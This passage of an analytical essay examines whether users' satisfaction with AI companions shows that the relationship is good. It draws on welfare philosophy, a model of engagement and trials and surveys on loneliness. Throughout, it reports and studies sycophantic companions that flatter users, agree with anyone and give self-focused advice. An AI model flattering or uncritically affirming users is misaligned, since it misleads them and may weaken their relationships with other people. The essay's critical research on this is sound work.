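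Satisfaction can even be higher where quality is lower. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four versions of a chatbot on everyday tasks: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. In a test of how well they kept to the truth under pressure in conversation, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the one without instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Yet people found the accurate version the least satisfying.

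If accuracy were all that mattered in those tasks, satisfaction would have been evidence against quality. But people also found the accurate version less respectful, so they may have disliked its manner more than its honesty. The texts they wrote with its help were no better than the rest, so its accuracy may not have helped them much. The tasks also weren't the kind of personal conversation people have with companions.

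### Informed, self-interested and judging well

Economists have a similar problem when they use what people are willing to pay for a policy to measure how much it would benefit them. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that being well off means getting what you prefer, because people sometimes want things for other people's sake, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But Hausman and McPherson think preferences can still be evidence of welfare when people are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them.

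Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, divides Hausman's later version of this view into three conditions:

- People have true beliefs about their alternatives.
- They can judge what is good for them.
- They choose for their own good.

Someone who unknowingly drinks arsenic doesn't meet the condition about beliefs, so her choice is no evidence that the drink is good for her. Someone who gives his sandwich to a starving stranger isn't choosing for his own good, so we can't infer that he is better off without it. The conditions are about preferences, but ratings also depend on knowledge and judgement.

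Many companion users don't know whether the AI would have agreed with anyone. In the live chat run by Cheng and colleagues, people called the affirming AI objective about as often as the disapproving one. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic, and the vast majority couldn't tell the two styles apart. Many noticed some difference but thought it came from how they had worded their questions. Yet 12 participants described chatbots they had used elsewhere that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing, so people can know that chatbots flatter users and still not notice when one is flattering them.

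The woman who quarrelled with her sister may be in this position. She could read an article about sycophancy and still believe that, in her case, the companion was right about the lunch. After a year with one companion, she also has little idea what a franker one would be like.

Most users probably choose a companion for their own good. The exceptions are people who feel they owe it something, like the Replika user who backed up her chats out of a sense of obligation. If she kept talking to it only because she felt responsible for it, that would be poor evidence that it was good for her. But she could still say honestly that the relationship had become a burden, so the condition that people act for their own good matters more for interpreting their choices than their ratings. The condition also fits relationships less well than shopping. Visiting a friend in hospital may do nothing for your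 own welfare, but being willing to do it is part of what makes the friendship good.

Users can judge some effects of an AI companion better than others. A user can tell whether a conversation comforted her. But she will find it much harder to tell whether a year of such conversations has made her less willing to call her sister, because she would need to know how willing she would have been without them.

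The companion may also influence her judgement of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that supportive relationships can give people the confidence to act independently, but that companions might instead influence their beliefs in ways that limit independent decisions. It calls the evidence on companions' psychological and social effects mixed. If the woman asks her companion whether their relationship is healthy and seems to hope for a yes, an affirming companion will probably say yes, and she may feel more certain without having learned anything.

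To decide whether these conditions hold, you need some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad. For relationships, the platitudes might be that it is good to have someone to talk to and bad to lose touch with a sister. Hersch objects that platitudes settle only the easy cases, and that they support other measures, such as life satisfaction surveys or health statistics, as much as preferences. When the measures disagree, Hausman's account gives no reason to favour one over another.

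The woman's companion is such a case, since she rates it nine out of ten but hasn't spoken to her sister for a year. Hausman's conditions can still help a little here by showing which evidence is in doubt. Her rating is weaker evidence because she doesn't know how readily the companion agrees, but that doesn't change the fact that the sisters aren't speaking. Studies that follow users over time, such as the three-week one by Ibrahim and colleagues, can help show whether satisfaction and other outcomes usually agree.

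### When people learn to want less

People can also be satisfied because they have stopped wanting what they can't have. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in his 1983 book *Sour grapes* to criticise theories that judge a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. On such a theory, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster called preferences formed in this way *adaptive*.

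A man who has failed to make friends in a new city might decide that people are tiresome and that his AI companion is all he needs. He would rate it highly, but he might rate a much worse companion highly too. An affirming companion could make this more likely because it would tend to agree that people are tiresome, while a friend might ask whether he had given his new colleagues a fair chance.

Philosophers disagree about which preferences count as adaptive. Ingrid Robeyns compares their accounts in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter on the education website LibreTexts. Elster calls a preference adaptive based on how it formed. People give up a desire without realising it, because it hurts to want something out of reach. He doesn't say whether the thing they gave up would have been good for them.

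Martha Nussbaum has a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, and she worries about people who don't want them because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unthinking habit. Serene Khader's definition of an adaptive preference is stricter. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and if we think they wouldn't have formed it in better conditions.

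These definitions exclude many users who might seem to have settled for too little. One disabled woman interviewed by Manoli and colleagues valued a Replika that wouldn't reject her. If she would still prefer human relationships when possible, like nearly all the Replika users in that study, she differs from Elster's fox because she hasn't persuaded herself that she doesn't want them. Her liking for Replika is adaptive in Khader's sense only if it conflicts with her flourishing, and it probably doesn't if the conversations cheer her up and don't keep her away from other people.

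Khader also warns that outsiders looking for adaptive preferences may mistake a practical obstacle, such as a town with no accessible buses, for a psychological one. They may miss a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to an unfamiliar culture or class. Robeyns concludes that adaptation is real but easy to exaggerate. In data on British people born in 1970, Tania Burchardt found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could stay in education chose to do so, but David Clark found only limited support for claims about adaptation in poor countries.

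The same comparison would be harder to interpret for companion users. If lonely people rated a companion more highly than people with many friends did, they might have lower standards, but the companion might also be helping them more.

Adapting to limited options can also be wise. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences formed this way are fully rational, and that we can identify them by the person's own appraisal. Someone who couldn't become an opera singer and grew to love teaching isn't necessarily fooling herself. By this standard, a user who knows why he came to prefer his companion, and approves of that preference on reflection, has nothing to correct. But his approval is weaker evidence that the preference is rational if he reached it by talking it over with the companion.

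Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that AI companion companies exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. If they are right, these companies benefit when customers expect little from other people, and have no commercial reason to raise those expectations.

### Wanting one more reply

A person can also want two incompatible things at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

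Their model of online platforms divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a considered self, which thinks ahead. They wrote it for streams of posts and videos, but it also fits a conversation with a companion. Suppose that each reply the woman wants is worth 2 to her and each reply after she has had enough is worth nothing. Every reply also costs her 1, which is the value of what she could have been doing instead. After each reply, there is a chance p that something in it, such as a compliment, draws her into continuing without a thought. Otherwise, her considered self decides, and it stops once she has had enough. On average, the number of unwanted replies is:

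unwanted replies = p ÷ (1 − p)

The table shows what happens if the company changes the companion in different ways. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | p | Wanted replies | Unwanted replies | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More compelling | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Extremely compelling | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

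Making the companion more worthwhile lengthens the average conversation from six replies to nine, and so does making it more compelling. A company that only counted replies couldn't tell the two changes apart, but the first nearly doubles the woman's net benefit and the second takes away most of it. If the companion were extremely compelling, her considered self would see that a conversation would leave her worse off, and wouldn't open the app at all. So as the companion became more compelling, her use would rise and then suddenly stop. This is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain why some of a platform's heaviest users quit "cold turkey". It can happen even when a company wants its users to be happy, as the platform in the model does, if it assumes that they want whatever they do.

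Although the model only covers use, the same conflict between impulse and considered judgment could also affect satisfaction ratings. Users rely more on considered judgment when they rate a whole year than when they give a quick thumbs-up.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) includes a post by a teenager who quit Character.AI after realising they had spent a whole summer talking to AI instead of getting closer to a real romance. Until then, their heavy use would have looked like enthusiasm. But a user's later view isn't always wiser. Another poster could not imagine showing the chats to future friends because it would be "way too humiliating", which is a fear of what others will think and not obviously a judgement about the chats. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's real preferences are the ones they hold on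 reflection. That assumption works less well for someone who, on reflection, is mainly embarrassed.

### The people nobody asks

Surveys of companion users usually miss the people who have stopped using one. Suppose 100 people try the invented companion that doesn't flatter, and 60 are satisfied while the other 40 leave. A survey a year later would find that every user was satisfied, although a third of the remaining relationships were poor. The departures make the companion look better than it was for the people who tried it. They don't change how much you can learn from one user's satisfaction, since a satisfied user still has a 67% chance of having a good relationship.

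Measuring satisfaction only once can be misleading, as research on marriage shows. *Marital happiness, marital duration, and the u-shaped curve* (Vanlaningham, Johnson and Amato, 2001) found in a single survey that happiness was lower in the middle years of marriage and higher again in the later ones, as earlier researchers had reported. But among people followed for 17 years, happiness fell at every stage of marriage, with no late recovery. One likely reason for the difference is that many unhappy couples had divorced before reaching the later years, so the single survey didn't count them among the long-married, though the generations may also have differed.

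But Paul Amato, one of the researchers, has since stressed that average marital quality doesn't decline among couples who stay together, in an interview with ElHage titled *For Most Couples Who Stay the Course, Marriage Gets Better With Time*. This doesn't tell newlyweds what to expect, because they don't yet know whether they will stay together.

People can leave a chatbot much more easily than a marriage, so this problem may develop faster with AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* reports a survey of Character.AI users in which 108 of the 439 people who answered again after about a year had quit. Those who used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to stay. Using it mainly for companionship made no clear difference to whether people stayed.

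However, some people leave for reasons other than dissatisfaction. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. One said that the relationship "wasn't healthy", and another shared less with his companion because it kept forgetting what he had told it. But some gradually relied on their companions less because their exams were over or their social lives had improved. A companion that helps someone through a hard term and then becomes unnecessary may have been a very good one, and a survey of current users would miss it too. Some of the teenagers who left Character.AI had liked it but were annoyed by new filters that blocked even hugs. Researchers therefore can't count every departure as a failure.

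### The case for trusting users

The woman knows things that no researcher does: whether she sleeps better after talking to her companion, how lonely she was at home before, and how much a good evening matters to her compared with a sister she may never have liked much. Reasonable people weigh these things differently. An outsider who thinks she should care more about her sister disagrees with her values but hasn't shown that she made a mistake.

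Users' reports have also held up in at least one experiment. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found signs in reviews of companion apps that the apps made users less lonely, then confirmed the effect experimentally. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did. It also cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer helped more than texting with an AI, although the human pairs had briefly met in person first.

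Users were therefore right that companions made them feel better, but they couldn't know whether texting a stranger would have done more. They can best judge how the relationship feels and how much that matters to them. They are less able to compare it with things they haven't tried, and they can't judge what the companion would have told the sister.

Outsiders have also misjudged unconventional relationships. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and 16 US states still banned interracial marriage in 1967. Many people in these relationships said they were happy, and critics explained their happiness away. Critics can easily do the same to companion users by saying that they have adapted their preferences to limited options or are acting on impulse. If a critic treats every satisfied user as deluded and every dissatisfied one as perceptive, no user's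 report can count in a companion's favour.

This history gives us good reason to ignore the feeling that a relationship is strange, and to ask critics for evidence that users would be just as satisfied with a poor companion. But it doesn't show that satisfaction with an affirming companion is strong evidence of a good relationship. The woman's rating is doubtful because her companion readily agrees with anyone, and a rich man's rating of a conventional friendship with someone on his payroll would be just as doubtful for the same reason.

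Someone who thinks relationship quality consists only of the user's satisfaction can reject the whole argument. On that view, nobody is satisfied in a poor relationship, so P(S|not Q) is zero and a sincere report of satisfaction shows that the relationship is good. This reply is valid, but it will persuade only people who already accept that view of quality.

The intermediate position is that only a user's informed verdict settles whether the relationship is good. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports a similar view of welfare, in which satisfying people's informed preferences is what welfare consists of, not just a sign of it.

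Even with the companion that pleases everyone, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the relationship is good, not evidence that it is bad. It should make you slightly more confident in the relationship. If nobody can tell whether the woman's evenings are good for her, outsiders have a reason to leave her alone.

### Happy couples see each other through rose-tinted glasses

Human couples also see each other in a flattering light, and this seems to go with happiness. *The Benefits of Positive Illusions* (Murray, Holmes and Griffin, 1996) studied 98 dating couples and 82 couples who were married, engaged or living together. Each person rated themselves and their partner from 1 to 9 on 21 traits, such as patience, laziness and wit. Overall, people saw their partners more positively than the partners saw themselves. In the mostly married group, men rated themselves 6.2 on average, while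 the women rated them 6.6. People were happier with the relationship when they idealised their partner, and also when their partner idealised them.

If being idealised makes people happier in a marriage, it is hard to see why it should count against a relationship with an AI. Idealising a partner also doesn't have to end in disappointment. *Positive illusions in marital relationships* followed 168 newlywed couples for 13 years. It counted people as idealising their partner if they thought the partner was more agreeable than the partner's everyday behaviour suggested. Newlyweds who did this were less likely to fall out of love later.

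Some psychologists don't accept that illusions are what helps. *A Test of Positive Illusions Versus Shared Reality Models of Relationship Satisfaction* (2017) contrasts this view with *shared reality theory*, which emphasises the benefits of seeing partners as they see themselves. That theory would fit the finding that married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought highly of them. Murray and colleagues also point out that their data can't show causation, so people may idealise their partners because they are happy with them.

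The research on couples shows that a relationship can be satisfying, and love can last, without a perfectly accurate view of the other person. So a companion's rosy view of its user doesn't by itself make the relationship a poor one. But these studies measured satisfaction and love, so we can't use them to determine whether satisfaction is a sign of anything else. If flattery pleased people equally in good and bad marriages, Murray and colleagues would still have found the same link between idealisation and happiness.

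The illusions in these couples were also modest and had some basis in fact. People who rated themselves more highly tended to get higher ratings from their partners too, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.45, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. A companion that tells every user they hold the family together isn't responding to anything about them. Thinking highly of people is also different from approving of everything they do. A husband who believes his wife is the kindest person he knows can still tell her she was unfair to her sister.

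## What happens over time to people who are satisfied with an affirming AI?

Researchers find few changes over a few weeks. In the longest experiment on affirmation itself, people who used an affirming AI liked it more than those who used a neutral one liked theirs, but they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people. In trials of supportive chatbots, people's moods improved, but there was little sign of a lasting drop in loneliness. Surveys of companion users have produced conflicting results, partly because they compare different kinds of people.

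### Expecting more effort from friends

An affirming AI may change what people expect from their friends. In the third of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 American adults to describe a personal problem and name the friend, relative or partner they would normally take it to. Participants discussed the problem with an affirming or a neutral AI, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go.

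People who had used the affirming AI expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, there would be about a 55% chance that the affirming AI's user expected to need more effort, and about a 57% chance that they felt more strongly that they had talked enough.

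The woman who quarrelled with her sister might normally ring her oldest friend. After an AI has spent half an hour telling her she was right, she may see the call as hard work, since she would have to tell the whole story again and her friend might take the sister's side. Feeling talked out isn't always bad, since she may have calmed down and her friend may be glad not to hear the story again. Answers to the question don't show whether someone has settled a problem or is avoiding a second opinion. Participants also only predicted how much effort these conversations would take, so nobody knows whether they would actually have taken more.

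Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether affirmation could damage relationships by making users blame the other person more. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with an affirming AI led to no more blame, and no less effort to see the other side, than one with a neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues did find that people were less willing to apologise after affirmation than after disapproval, but that isn't the same as blaming the other person.

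### Three weeks of affirmation

In their fourth study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. The sample matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. About 84% of them completed all 12, and dropout didn't differ reliably across the three AI groups.

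Users of the affirming AI felt more understood, found the AI more helpful, and felt better after talking to it than users of the neutral AI did. They also had stronger intentions to follow its advice, although that advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other AIs' advice.

The table shows how the two groups differed in other ways. Intellectual humility means readiness to accept that you might be wrong.

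| Outcome | Affirming AI compared with neutral AI (d) |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03, no clear difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08, no clear difference |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01, no clear difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06, no clear difference |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's life | 0.11, could be chance (p = 0.08) |

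After three weeks, users of the affirming AI also showed no detectable advantage in emotional wellbeing over users of the neutral or challenging AI, even though they liked their AI more and felt understood by it.

The two groups' average social satisfaction differed by only 0.19 points on a seven-point scale (5.51 compared with 5.70), and both groups were fairly happy with their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the affirming AI as reducing satisfaction, but the neutral AI may have raised it instead. A comparison with the group that had no AI could have shown which happened, but that group answered only the first and last surveys, and the researchers seem to have asked about social satisfaction in the weekly ones.

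Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. The researchers had planned to collect it, but it wasn't one of their four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for getting advice from AI over friends and family clearly changed. When researchers test many outcomes, one or two may differ by chance, so the social satisfaction result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The choice of topics probably also overstates the average effect of an affirming AI. Participants picked from 16 prompts about doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose these because uncritical approval could do harm there. This is a sensible way to look for harm, but in ordinary use an affirming AI also responds to harmless topics, such as good exam results.

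### Why other people might seem less satisfying

Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because they compared others with the AI. Their evidence is a gap score:

gap = how understood people felt by others − how understood they felt by the AI

People in both groups felt better understood by other people than by the AI, but the average gap was 0.56 points with the neutral AI and only 0.13 with the affirming one. The woman might once have found it kind if her brother told her that the quarrel would blow over. After three weeks with a companion that asks about every detail, she might think he isn't really listening.

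A mediation analysis attributed 0.079 points of the 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction, or 41%, to the narrower gap. The rest of the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the gap. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the difference when the researchers considered it separately. They conclude that what mattered was how close the AI came to the people in users' lives.

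The comparison explanation is plausible, but a gap score is a weak way to test it. Suppose two users both rate the AI 5 for understanding, but one rates the people around her 6 and the other rates them 4. The second user has the smaller gap. She will probably also be less satisfied with her social life because she feels less understood by the people around her, even if she never compares them with the AI. A smaller gap could therefore go with low social satisfaction because the score includes users' ratings of the people around them. This would also explain why the gap mattered but feeling understood by the AI did not.

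The unexplained part of the difference, about 0.11 points, is also larger than the part the gap explains. It was too small for this study to distinguish from zero, but it may not be zero. A better test would remind only some users of the AI just before asking about their friends. If people are making comparisons, the reminder should lower their ratings more when the AI has been affirming.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

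The best-known evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, in which De Freitas and colleagues found that companions made users less lonely. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) describe this as relief during the interaction, and say that De Freitas and colleagues examined feeling heard as an explanation. If feeling heard is the cause, then something users like about companions also helps them, at least briefly.

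The University of British Columbia (UBC) trial in which texting a random peer helped more than texting an AI tested whether such relief lasts. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Some chatted with Sam, an AI designed to listen, validate their feelings and check in on them. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

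Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did. But it left students in a less negative mood than journaling, so anyone who judged Sam by how they felt afterwards would have thought it was working.

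Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students expressed less empathy to Sam than to each other. Li suggests that people need to give care as well as receive it, which fits the view that a good relationship includes looking after someone. However, the trial didn't vary how much care students gave, and a human partner has other advantages. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that a fellow student can invite you to a study group. Petrova also notes that most of these students weren't very lonely at the start, which left less room for Sam to help.

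Students' behavior after the trial was a better guide to their loneliness than their moods were. A third of those with human partners swapped contact details, while very few kept talking to Sam. But behavior was an imperfect guide, because students were more likely to continue with Sam than with the journal, and neither had made them less lonely.

A longer trial also found no overall benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. With only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those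 that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but its results count against large effects in either direction.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the largest of these trials outside the work on affirmation and relationship-seeking, the results depended heavily on who decided how long people talked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which appears to be the same one Shi and colleagues used to study changing preferences. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, each randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

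On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everybody used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

People who chose to talk for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the AI and less sociable than lighter users who started with similar scores. Heavy use may have caused this, but something else may have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for how lonely they were at the start wouldn't correct for that.

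People who used ChatGPT with the engaging voice talked to it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who used text. Yet among people who spent the same amount of time with it, engaging-voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. So the version people used more wasn't necessarily worse for them. This comparison isn't perfect either, because it adjusts for time spent, which the voice itself had changed.

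The trial didn't deliberately vary how much the AI affirmed users, but the text version validated their feelings most often, in about 15% of its messages, compared with 11% for the engaging voice and 9% for the neutral one. Text users also had slightly worse outcomes than voice users with the same level of usage. Text and voice differ in too many other ways to attribute this to validation, particularly since people also disclosed more in text.

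Fang and colleagues also asked people what they thought of the AI at the end. These opinions are the closest the trial came to measuring satisfaction, and they pointed in different directions:

- People who saw the AI as a friend socialised less and were more dependent on it.
- People who trusted the AI more were also more dependent on it.
- People who thought the AI recognised and cared about their troubles socialised more.

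The links were weak, and Fang and colleagues treat them as ideas to test, but they are still a good reason to distinguish between kinds of satisfaction. A user who finds an AI caring and a user who thinks of it as a friend might both rate it nine out of ten, but differ in how much they socialize with other people.

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which varied how much relationship-seeking behavior the AI showed, also found no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

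### Why surveys of users disagree

Surveys can reach people who chose a companion for themselves, but two recent ones from China seem to contradict each other.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou in the spring of 2026. They compared 168 people who used AI for company or comfort with 259 who didn't, including some who used it only for practical tasks. Loneliness scores ran from 3 to 9. After adjusting for things such as education, health and living alone, Chen and colleagues found that users were less lonely, especially if they had few friends and relatives to rely on:

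difference in loneliness = −1.175 + 0.587 × (network score − 15.7) ÷ 5

The network score runs from 0 to 30, and higher scores mean more people to talk to and ask for help.

| Network score | Users' loneliness compared with nonusers' |
|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | −1.61 |
| 16 (median) | −1.14 |
| 20 (upper quartile) | −0.67 |

At the average network score, the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, far larger than any difference in the trials. Companions may help isolated older people more than they help students, as one of the UBC researchers suggests. But older people who try a chatbot may already be more outgoing or in better spirits. In Guangzhou, 18% of users had a primary education or less, compared with 31% of nonusers. Chen and colleagues adjusted for education but had no record of how lonely users were before they started using AI. They also recruited through health centres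 and community activities, which probably missed the most isolated people.

Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 companion users aged 18 to 29. Those who used companions more were lonelier, with a correlation of 0.35. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that users were less lonely than nonusers. Both findings could be true if, for example, lonely people who never try a companion are lonelier than those who do, and the loneliest users use it most.

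The Guangzhou survey shows a similar pattern. Among the users surveyed, each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. A user about 1.5 points more dependent than average would therefore be roughly as lonely as a comparable nonuser.

Xiao also asked whether AI had taken time away from seeing people, and users who said so were lonelier. These answers may be unreliable, because companion use had a correlation of 0.44 with believing that AI had replaced time with people, but only −0.11 with how often users saw friends and family. Lonely people may blame their chatbot for a lack of social contact that it didn't cause.

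### Who answers surveys about companions

In the most detailed survey of users, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and examined 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 of them. The study had no comparison group of nonusers.

Only 12% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots, and their wellbeing scores were about half a point lower than those of other users who were equally involved with the chatbots. Wellbeing was also lower among people who described their chatbot with words such as "friend", and, among participants who donated their chats, it was lower for those whose chats more often involved companionship.

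The researchers' involvement scale covered time spent using the chatbots, whether people were proud to use them, and whether they would be sorry to lose them, so it partly measures satisfaction. The link between involvement and wellbeing depended on what people used the chatbots for. The table shows how much wellbeing changed with each extra standard deviation of involvement or self-disclosure.

| | Used mainly for something else | Used mainly for companionship |
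|---|---|---|
| More involved with the chatbots | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| More willing to disclose personal matters | +0.08 | −0.30 |

Involvement was associated with wellbeing among people who mostly wanted entertainment or help, but almost unrelated to it among people who wanted company. This result is tentative because the companionship group had only about 130 people, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from how people described their chatbot.

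Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than a single survey can. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. They say low wellbeing may lead people to use companions, rather than companion use lowering wellbeing, but both may be true. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries in which loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which in turn seemed to make them lonelier.

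How researchers recruit users also affects the results. The Character.AI survey was limited to people who had used the service for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots, so it excluded anyone who gave up after a week. People who donated their chats had lower wellbeing and were more willing to disclose personal matters than those who didn't, so the donated chats may make ordinary use look more troubled than it is.

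Several of the same researchers ran the year-long study in *Living with AI Companions*. People who were still heavily involved with chatbots at the end had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with others in person seemed to account for most of the link. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots had replaced that time or whether these people saw few others to begin with.

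Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Happier people and heavier users were less likely to come back. This can create a link between heavy use and unhappiness that didn't exist before. Suppose that the first survey has 100 people of each of four kinds, and that they return at these invented rates:

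| | Happy people who return | Unhappy people who return | Share of returners who are happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 33% |
| Light users | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 40% |

At the start, half of each group was happy. Among those who return, heavy users look unhappier than light users, although chatbots had no effect on anyone. The researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing and for many differences between people who did and didn't return, which should remove much of this distortion. They couldn't adjust for things they hadn't measured. For example, losing a job during the year might make someone unhappier, give them more time for chatbots and lead them to take more paid surveys.

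### How well satisfaction predicts other outcomes

Satisfaction predicts well how people feel just after a conversation, but in the studies so far it predicts little else. People rated the affirming AI more highly, but it did not increase their humility, emotional wellbeing or sense of being understood by others. Sam improved people's moods but did not reduce their loneliness. The better-liked AIs also did little measurable harm, so high satisfaction is not a warning sign by itself.

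These trials compare AIs, though, not the users of each AI. A more popular AI could fail to help people on average even if its most satisfied users were much better off than the rest. To find out whether satisfied users do better, researchers would need to ask users how satisfied they are and check on the same people months later. The year-long study of Character.AI users comes closest. Early involvement with the chatbots was almost unrelated to later wellbeing after accounting for earlier wellbeing, with a standardised link of about −0.06, where 0 means no link and −1 is close to the strongest possible. If the researchers used the same involvement scale as before, it covered time spent as well as pride in using the chatbots and sorrow at losing them, so it is only a rough substitute for satisfaction.

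Dissatisfaction may be more informative than satisfaction. For example, in the study by Sharma and colleagues, some Claude users regretted acting on its advice and rated it poorly.

Because the trials were short, they could miss both harm and benefit. If the woman begins to enjoy evenings with her friends slightly less, she is unlikely to cancel dinners already in her diary, but she might arrange fewer the following year. A three-week study would miss that change. It would also miss a shy user who practises with a companion for six months and then joins a choir. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* and found the best evidence for therapy chatbots, which reduced some people's symptoms in the short term. They describe the evidence that companions reduce loneliness over the long term as still emerging.

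Other gaps come from who uses companions. In the trial with OpenAI, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot and some may not have wanted one, so the results may understate how much companions help or harm people who seek them out. Surveys include people who seek them out, but can't separate the effects of a companion from the reasons for wanting one. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) tried to address this by matching Reddit users who took up companions with similar people who didn't. Users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts after taking up companions, but in 18 interviews, users also described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations. Matching can't rule out that a painful event, such as a bereavement, led people both to try a companion and to write about their distress.

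A trial could recruit only people who want an AI companion and randomly assign them to get one immediately or after six months. Since everyone would want a companion, that wish couldn't explain any difference between the groups. If half of the immediate group got an affirming companion and half a neutral one, the trial could also show whether the companion that users like more leaves them better off.

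## Which measures would tell more than satisfaction?

Researchers would learn more from checking users' ratings against other evidence than from using longer questionnaires, because people who like a companion tend to agree with almost anything good about it. This evidence could include how users get on without the companion, what their friends notice and how the companion treats someone who is in the wrong. Each of these measures can mislead by itself, so the best study would combine several.

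### What a "yes" means when the partner is a chatbot

Researchers who want more than a single rating usually add a questionnaire. Psychologists wrote many of these for human partners, and later researchers put "the AI" in place of "my partner". Others have written new ones for AI. Users say how far they agree with statements such as:

- "My connection with [Name] involves mutual care", from Banks (2025), *Measuring Machine Companionship*
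- "I miss seeing the AI companion", from *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025)
- "I feel that the AI genuinely cares about me", from an early draft by Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*

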